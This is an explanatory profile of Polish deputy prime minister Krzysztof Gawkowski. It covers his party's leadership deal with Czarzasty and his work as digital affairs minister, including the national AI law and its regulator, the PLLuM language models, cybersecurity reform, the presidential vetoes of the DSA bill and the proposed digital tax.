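Czarzasty waited until 11 December to announce that he was running. His three potential rivals stood beside him and spoke about the need for stability. He said he wanted all of them in the party leadership, with Gawkowski as first vice-chairman. Three days later, Czarzasty was the only candidate.

The deal was less generous than it looked, because Czarzasty had already won. He had spent the autumn touring the regions, where his allies took over most of the party's branches. Tomasz Słomka, a political scientist at the University of Warsaw, told XYZ that many activists had misread Czarzasty's hints that the speakership would be the end of his career. They expected him to make room for younger politicians and did not notice how hard he was working to keep control. If Słomka is right, Gawkowski either made the same mistake or saw the result coming and accepted what he could get.

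Czarzasty kept at least the main part of the bargain. Polskie Radio's *Poland's New Left elects leadership* (2025) reports that the congress chose new deputy leaders and made Kulasek secretary general. XYZ's *A bittersweet year for Poland's left and the outlook for 2026* lists Gawkowski, Dziemianowicz-Bąk and Trela as members of the party's executive board. Gawkowski's seat on the board is well documented, but the title of first vice-chairman appears only as something Czarzasty wanted to give him.

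As in 2016, Gawkowski competed with Czarzasty and ended up as a senior member of Czarzasty's team. Party leaders serve four-year terms, so the next regular leadership election is due in late 2029, two years after the next parliamentary election.

### Four deputy prime ministers

When Tusk's government took office, only the smaller partners had deputy prime ministers. Tusk ended that arrangement in the July 2025 reshuffle by promoting his foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski. On 20 October 2026, while defending his finance minister, Andrzej Domański, against a no-confidence motion, Tusk told the Sejm he would ask President Nawrocki to promote Domański too (Money.pl, *Domański wicepremierem?*, 2026). Nawrocki made the appointment a month later.

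| Deputy prime minister | Party | Ministry | Deputy since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz | PSL | Defence | 13 December 2023 |
| Krzysztof Gawkowski | New Left | Digital affairs | 13 December 2023 |
| Radosław Sikorski | Civic Coalition | Foreign affairs | 24 July 2025 |
| Andrzej Domański | Civic Coalition | Finance and economy | 20 November 2026 |

President Nawrocki had little say in Domański's promotion. His chief of staff, Paweł Szefernaker, said that Domański would not have been promoted if the decision had been Nawrocki's, according to Nasz Dziennik's *Prezydent dokonał zmian w rządzie* (2026). Interia Biznes' *Czy wicepremier Domański będzie mocniejszy niż minister?* (2026) called the promotion a political gesture that gave him no real new powers over economic policy.

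Gawkowski kept all his powers, but his title became less distinctive because he was now one of four deputy prime ministers rather than one of two. The other three run defence, foreign affairs and finance, which are all more important departments than his.

The Left's votes strengthen Gawkowski's position in the coalition. The governing parties had about 237 deputies in late 2026, six more than a majority, and would have lost that majority without the Left's 21. On 17 November those 21 deputies helped Tusk defeat an attempt to replace him with the right-wing politician Marek Jurek, by 242 votes to 200. Tusk therefore could not easily dismiss Gawkowski against the Left's wishes.

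However, the votes belong to the party, which Czarzasty leads. If he wanted someone else in the job, Tusk would have little reason to refuse. There was no public sign in 2026 that Czarzasty wanted to replace Gawkowski. Gawkowski was deputy prime minister and minister of digital affairs when he attended Domański's appointment at the presidential palace on 20 November, and he still held both posts in early December.

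## What has he done and argued as minister of digital affairs?

### The book he brought with him

Before he became minister, Gawkowski wrote *Cyberkolonializm* ("Cybercolonialism", 2018), a survey of about 340 pages covering topics from internet addiction and car hacking to military drones, smart cities and brain implants. Judging by its headings, the book seems to be more a catalogue of digital dangers and conveniences than an argument for a single thesis. The title suggests an argument about powerful outsiders ruling weaker countries through technology, and one chapter heading calls data "the gold of our times", but no chapter or section heading mentions sovereignty or dependence on foreign suppliers.

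In the chapter on internet law, Gawkowski asked whether the author of an abusive comment or the website that carries it should be held responsible. He noted that a website has to decide whether a comment is illegal before any court has ruled, that it may get this wrong, and that its owners fear accusations of censorship. He then asked whether any of that would satisfy a parent whose child had been flooded with hate. He gave no firm answer and called the problem a great challenge. As minister he has had to take a position, which led to his longest dispute with the president.

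He also worked on a technical committee of the Polish Committee for Standardization, the national standards body, though little is known about what he did there.

### Technological sovereignty

In September 2026, Gawkowski marked his first 1,000 days in office with an article in Rzeczpospolita, *Cyfrowe przyspieszenie Polski*. He wrote that Poles had grown used to the most important technologies coming from abroad and that this had to end (Gawkowski, 2026). He wants Poland and Europe to have their own infrastructure, data, AI models and specialists, because the economy and national security increasingly depend on them.

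His main example is PLLuM, a family of Polish language models that his ministry finances. The ministry also supports Bielik, a separate Polish model. Two "AI factories" are under construction in Kraków and Poznań. These are supercomputing centres where companies, scientists and public offices will be able to train and run AI systems. Gawkowski also wants Poland to host a much larger "gigafactory".

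PLLuM is only partly independent of foreign companies. Its developers built the first versions, released in February 2025, by further training open models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Poland benefits from being able to run these models on its own computers, where nobody abroad can switch them off. But developers who start from a foreign model still depend on foreign companies to publish the next one.

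Sharper criticism concerns the technology the state buys. In July 2026 the Polish Economics Network (Polska Sieć Ekonomii), a left-leaning association, published a report on Poland's dependence on foreign technology. Spider's Web covered the report in an openly angry article, *Wielka chmura, mały rozum. Jak polskie państwo robi autosabotaż* (2026). According to the article, Poland's trade deficit in digital products passed 60 billion złoty in 2025, and public offices spent at least 7 billion złoty on IT systems in 2024. The article also criticizes the state for having no central audit of this spending and not knowing where the money ends up.

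An association of Polish cloud companies commissioned the report, and its members would gain if the state bought less from American suppliers. The trade deficit is also weak evidence against Gawkowski, since it includes everything that private firms and households buy. The missing audit is a stronger criticism, because a minister who wants the state to rely less on foreign suppliers needs to know how much it pays them.

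### The AI law

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI and sets rules for risky ones, such as systems that help decide whom to hire. It applies directly in every member state, but each state had until August 2025 to choose the authorities that enforce it. Poland's law is dated 3 July 2026, and Nawrocki signed it on 24 July, almost a year late.

The law creates a Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence, which can inspect AI systems, fine companies, and remove from the market any systems that break the rules. Dziennik Ustaw's *Ustawa z dnia 3 lipca 2026 r. o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026), the official text, gives the commission seven members: a chair, two deputies, and one member each from the regulators for competition, finance, broadcasting and telecommunications. The Sejm appoints the chair for five years with the Senate's consent. The law does not cover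 defence or the secret services. The prime minister, or a minister who coordinates the secret services, checks how those services use AI.

A company unsure whether its system is legal can pay 150 złoty, set out its own reading of the law, and ask the commission whether it is right. The commission has 30 days to reply, or 60 in complicated cases. If it misses the deadline, the company's reading counts as the commission's opinion. Gabriela Bar, a technology lawyer quoted in Rzeczpospolita's *Od dziś nowe prawo dla AI w Polsce* (2026), thought this procedure might be one of the most practical parts of the law. The deadline is also a risk for a new regulator that is still hiring, because a backlog would let companies' readings take effect without review. The commission can correct such an opinion later, but a company that relied on it must not suffer for doing so.

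The part the ministry advertised most was the regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies test new AI systems under the commission's supervision. Polskie Radio's *Poland to launch AI testing 'sandbox'* (2026) reports that companies will be able to check whether a system meets the rules without facing penalties during early testing. Small and medium-sized firms take part for free, but places are limited and the commission will choose the applicants with the most points. Paula Skrzypecka, another technology lawyer, told Rzeczpospolita in *Skargi na AI i piaskownice dla firm* (2026) that she had never come across a project that really gained momentum from a sandbox. She thought it could still help firms that build systems for public offices and need to learn how those offices work.

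Gawkowski presented the law as serving both industry and the public. In netTG.pl's *AI pod kontrolą i z zielonym światłem dla biznesu* (2026), he said it would support new technology, help people understand and control AI systems, and make users safer. His deputy Dariusz Standerski, who oversaw the law, explained most of the details.

### Who would run the regulator?

Under the law, the commission's members are independent. However, Łozińska (2026), in *Kto pokieruje polskim nadzorem nad sztuczną inteligencją?*, reported on 11 September that the only candidate so far to lead the commission was Pamela Krzypkowska, deputy director of the GovTech department in Gawkowski's ministry. The ministry also provides the commission's administrative support.

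A day earlier, according to Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog's *Apel o jawny wybór przewodniczącego KRiBSI* (2026), 22 civic organisations had asked the speakers of the Sejm and the Senate to publish the list of candidates and hold a public hearing. One of the speakers was Czarzasty, Gawkowski's party leader. The hearing took place in the Senate on 15 September. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Pierwsze kontrole sztucznej inteligencji już w planie* (2026), civic groups questioned Krzypkowska about the regulator's independence, and she said its first inspections would cover systems that assess employees' emotions and apps that "undress" people in photographs.

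The Sejm appointed her three days later, subject to the Senate's consent (WirtualneMedia.pl's *Sejm powołał szefową Komisji Rozwoju i Bezpieczeństwa AI* (2026)). Her background gave her knowledge of the subject that few outsiders had. But she would also have to judge public offices that use AI, including her former ministry.

### What he says about AI risks

Gawkowski mostly talks about AI as something Poland should build and regulate. The dangers he mentions are immediate. After the president's veto in November 2026, he told Rzeczpospolita that thousands of accounts had appeared on his social media within two days, many with posts that looked AI-generated. In his September article, he wrote that the government was developing expertise in AI safety, but he did not explain which risks he meant.

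He appears to have said little as minister about people losing control of advanced AI or AI causing a catastrophe. He has known of the idea for years. *Cyberkolonializm* has a section of about three pages called "Machine revolts", and its last chapter is titled "Conclusion or the end of the world?" He may have said little partly because the European Commission supervises the companies that make the most capable general-purpose models, while national regulators in the EU deal mainly with particular uses. But he could still raise the subject as a deputy prime minister who is also responsible for cybersecurity.

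### Cybersecurity and the strategy to 2035

The cybersecurity reform is probably the largest legal change Gawkowski has completed. It implements NIS2, an EU directive that requires organisations in important sectors to protect their systems and report serious attacks. Gawkowski says it raised the number of protected institutions from 1,000 to nearly 40,000, and that Poland will spend more than 5 billion złoty on cybersecurity in 2026. The first figure counts organisations with duties under the law, and raising it is easier than improving their defences. The reform came more than a year after the EU's October 2024 deadline.

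In June 2026 the government adopted a strategy for digitising the state by 2035. Interia Biznes' *Przyjęto nową strategię cyfryzacji państwa* (2026) reports that it promises fully digital versions of the main public services by 2030. Gawkowski says no earlier Polish document of its kind was as comprehensive. His own book lists many earlier strategies, from ePolska in 2001 to a 2013 plan that was supposed to run until 2030, though the new one may well be better.

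His best evidence of progress is the growth of mObywatel, the government's app for identity documents and official business, which existed before he took office. He says its users doubled in two and a half years and passed 12 million in May 2026. He also says more than 4,000 public bodies now manage their documents electronically, up from 140 in December 2023.

### The first DSA veto

The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law, requires online platforms to deal with illegal content and explain their decisions to users. It has applied in full since February 2024, but Poland needed its own law to name the responsible authorities and give them powers. The government's bill also let the head of the telecommunications regulator, UKE, order platforms to block illegal content.

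Nawrocki vetoed the bill in early January 2026. He agreed that children needed protection online but objected to how the blocking would work. An official would decide first, and a citizen who disagreed would have 14 days to object. Nawrocki called this absurd and said it replaced real control by the courts. He compared a government official deciding what people may publish to the Ministry of Truth in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nawrocki zawetował ustawę, ale rząd znalazł nietypowy sposób. To może się udać* (2026).

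The comparison was exaggerated, since the bill dealt with illegal content and allowed objections. But Nawrocki had found a weakness in the bill, because when an official's order comes first, the person whose post disappears has to challenge it, and many people will not bother.

The government could not overturn the veto because that takes three-fifths of the votes in the Sejm, or 276 if every deputy votes, far more than the coalition has. Nawrocki said that a fair bill could be ready within a month and invited the ministry to help write it. Katarzyna Szymielewicz, head of the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, said in July that Nawrocki had then gone silent for months.

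### Two bills and a second veto

The government split the proposal into two bills. One named the authorities that would apply the DSA, a step hardly anyone opposed, and the other contained the procedure for blocking content. Panoptykon had recommended the split before the January veto, but Szymielewicz said the government had seemed determined at the time to fight for the whole package.

She also proposed a compromise on the second bill. Most illegal content, such as scams and criminal threats, would go through the quick procedure, while courts, rather than UKE, would decide the small share of disputed cases. This would have addressed much of the president's objection without sending every fraudulent advertisement to a judge.

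The first bill passed. Nawrocki vetoed the second in November 2026. Gawkowski's answers to Rzeczpospolita suggest that the president had again warned of censorship and of a power to shut down whole platforms. Gawkowski challenged him to name the provision that allowed this. He said the government had made every change the president wanted, including immediate enforcement in cases of sexual crimes against children and a shorter wait before the law took effect. He added that PiS deputies had voted for the amendments in committee.

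These examples do not address the complaint Nawrocki made in January, because both would make the law work faster without moving any decision from an official to a court. Gawkowski had a stronger case when he asked the president to state in writing which articles he opposed and why. He promised public consultations and a new bill in January 2027.

The rest of his reply was much harsher. He called Nawrocki a lobbyist for the big platforms and said he would document every suicide and send the record to the president as proof of his guilt. He also said he had personally asked platforms to remove hateful posts about the president's family, especially his youngest daughter, and that they had done so. He meant that other families deserved the same protection. But by his own account, a minister got posts removed without a court, which is close to what the bill's opponents fear.

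Without the second law, the head of UKE can do little more than forward complaints about Meta to the authorities in Ireland, where the company has its European headquarters, and ask them to act. Poland already faces a case before the EU's Court of Justice for failing to apply the rules fully. Gawkowski said nobody could yet estimate a fine, but that he would send any fine to the presidential palace. The president is responsible for much of the delay since January 2026, but the government had already taken almost two years after the DSA took full effect to send him its first bill.

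### The digital tax

Gawkowski is preparing for another argument with Nawrocki, this time over a 3 per cent tax on what large technology companies earn in Poland from advertising, social media and selling user data. It would apply to groups with worldwide revenue above €1 billion and more than 25 million złoty a year from these services in Poland. The ministry published a draft at the end of July 2026 and expects the tax to raise nearly 31.7 billion złoty over ten years.

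In Rzeczpospolita's *Kolejne weto na horyzoncie?* (2026), Nawrocki said he would need an analysis showing that the tax was economically necessary and did not harm Poland's security. Poland relies on the United States for its defence, and Washington opposes such taxes, so the request was reasonable. He also accused Gawkowski of incompetence and complained that people had heard about the law but not seen it, although the draft had been public for more than two months.

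Gawkowski replied that the president was acting for lobbyists. He said the tax was about fair competition with Polish firms and that he was thinking more of Asian corporations than American ones. Google and Meta would also have to pay it, though emphasizing Asian companies may be useful when talking to Washington.

### An adviser from the industry

Two weeks later, Gawkowski had to defend his own links with the technology companies. Michał Kanownik sits on the Digitalisation Council, which advises the minister, and heads Cyfrowa Polska, an industry association whose members include Google, Apple and Meta. Cyfrowa Polska admits that it recommended him for the council, although the law does not include employers' associations among the organisations that may do so. Rzeczpospolita's *Google, Apple i Meta w tle sporu o doradcę ministra* (2026) reports that the prime minister's office confirmed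 the recommendation did not meet the legal requirements.

The ministry replied that Gawkowski had personally recommended Kanownik, which would make the appointment valid. It did not tell the newspaper when or how he had done so. Piotr Mieczkowski, who made the complaint, obtained documents that do not confirm the ministry's account. The ministry's defence is hard to accept until it produces a record of the recommendation.

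Mieczkowski has an interest in the matter too, since he sits on the board of another industry chamber and wants one of the other candidates to get Kanownik's seat. The prime minister's office also said that Kanownik had joined the council in the same way under Janusz Cieszyński, the PiS minister before Gawkowski.

Jan Olszczuk-Zygmuntowski, who co-chairs the association behind the July report on foreign technology, objected to Kanownik for a different reason. Kanownik had publicly argued that the digital tax would make Poland less attractive to foreign investors. Gawkowski is pressing ahead with the tax anyway, which suggests that Kanownik's association has limited influence over him. But it has good access to the ministry. naTemat.pl's *Nie 50 nowych artykułów, a 50 mld euro* reports that in September Kanownik interviewed Standerski on stage at the Economic Forum in Karpacz about how to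 reduce EU regulation of technology.
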